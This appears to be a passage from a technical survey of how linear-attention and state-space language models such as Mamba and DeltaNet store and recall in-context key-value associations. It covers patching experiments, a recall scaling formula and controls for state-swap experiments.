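A model with no attention layers has to recall earlier text through its recurrent layers. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compared four models with a fixed-size state to a softmax-attention model on 16 million tokens of ordinary text. About 1.7% of the tokens completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same text. On these, the fixed-size-state models had losses 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the softmax-attention model. All the models did about equally badly on the first appearance of a pair, so the difference is due to recall.

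One explanation is that exact associations get lost among the others in the matrix. In *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention*, Cui (2026) added a cache to each Gated DeltaNet layer that stored exact copies of the 64 key-value pairs whose writes had changed the matrix most. In models with 340 million parameters, perplexity on WikiText fell from 27.3 to 22.9, which suggests that the matrix alone had lost useful details of those pairs.

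Patching experiments show more directly how such models recall. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) extended patching from transformers to Mamba to locate where it recalls facts it learned in training. The results therefore don't show how the state stores associations from the current text.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, studied how models recall information given in their input. They trained small models on sequences of 32 key-value pairs followed by one of the keys. Corrupting that key where it first appeared made the models fail. They then restored the original activations at a single token in the second layer's input and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned.

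In transformers, restoring the token that holds the value fully restored the answer's probability. The first layer had attached the key to the value, and the second layer used that link to find it. In Mamba and DeltaNet, restoring that token had almost no effect, but restoring the final token, where the model gives its answer, returned the probability to its original level of 90% in Mamba and 85% in DeltaNet. The answer had reached the final token by the end of the first layer, so one recurrent layer had done both the storing and the lookup.

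Arora and colleagues then patched inside Mamba's layers. In nine of their ten Mamba models that had learned the task at least partly, restoring the output of the first layer's short convolution at the token after the value, which is the next key, recovered the answer. The convolution combines the key and the value at that token, so the layer stores the pair one step after the value. Removing the write for the value token would therefore probably not delete the association in these models.

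The location also depends on the task. When the distance between keys and values varied, Mamba could learn the task without a convolution, and it then used two layers, as a transformer does.

These interventions changed what went into the state but did not edit the matrix directly. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) examined the matrix itself in a simplified one-layer Mamba, which amounts to linear attention after a short convolution. They trained the model on sequences of key-value pairs. Its state looks like random numbers, so they multiplied it on one side by the weights that turn a reading into an output word, and on the other by the weights that turn a word into a query. This produced a table with a row for every possible value and a column for every possible key, and the table closely matched the pairs in the prompt.

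This shows that the state contains the pairs in a form the model's own weights can read. The second set of weights also gives the query for each key word, which is what a one-key patch needs. A researcher could use that query as the address, set a new value there, and check whether only that key's answer changes.

Koren and colleagues also derived a formula for how often such a model recalls correctly:

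p ≈ Φ(√(ND/(F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

Here N is the length of a key in the state, D the width of the model, F the number of pairs, V the size of the vocabulary, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The first term grows with the size of the state and shrinks as more pairs interfere. The second grows with the vocabulary, because more words could score higher than the right one by chance. With V = 1,024 and N = 16, a 95% success rate requires a width of about 58 for 16 pairs and about 144 for 64 pairs. The accuracies of trained models closely followed this curve, as did those of ordinary nonlinear Mamba models after an adjustment to one constant.

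### Controls for a state patch

A first check is to copy a model's complete memory out of one run and restore it in a fresh one. Villani did this with 16 contexts for each model and found that the output scores were identical. Villani also found that processing a text all at once gave different results from processing it in chunks, so both runs in a patching experiment should process their text the same way.

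Matching accuracy is a much weaker check than matching output scores. One of the models that Afendulev and colleagues tested had the kind of multi-token cache bug described earlier. Lookup accuracy can look normal despite such a bug, because the attention cache provides the right value. The output scores revealed the bug, because replacing the restored states with zeros did not change them at all until the researchers fed in the question one token at a time. After that, the same replacement changed the scores by up to 12.1.

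Jamba2-3B gave the predicted combination of value and language in 90 to 92% of crossed cases. When both memories came from the same context, it got both right in 86 to 89% of cases, so its errors in the crossed cases don't necessarily mean a weaker separation.

When a researcher swaps a state between two runs, the two prompts should have the same length and format. The researcher should count how often the answer changes to the other run's answer, since a fall in accuracy alone could come from any disturbance. A state from an unrelated text of the same length gives a baseline for such disturbance. It is a better baseline than a state of zeros, which normally occurs only at the start of a text.

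The researcher also has to decide whether to copy the convolution cache. Copying it along with the matrix keeps the two matched, but then either could have caused the effect. If both runs read a few identical tokens after their last difference, the lowest layer's convolution cache is the same in both, so it can't explain the effect in that layer. In higher layers, the inputs may still differ, and so may the caches.

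A one-key patch requires further checks. Computing (S′ − S)k beforehand shows whether the patch will change anything. If both runs store the same content at k, it won't, and a negative result is meaningless. Copying a change of the same size at an unrelated address shows whether the address matters. Asking about any other facts in the text shows whether the patch damaged them, which is most likely for facts whose keys overlap most with k.
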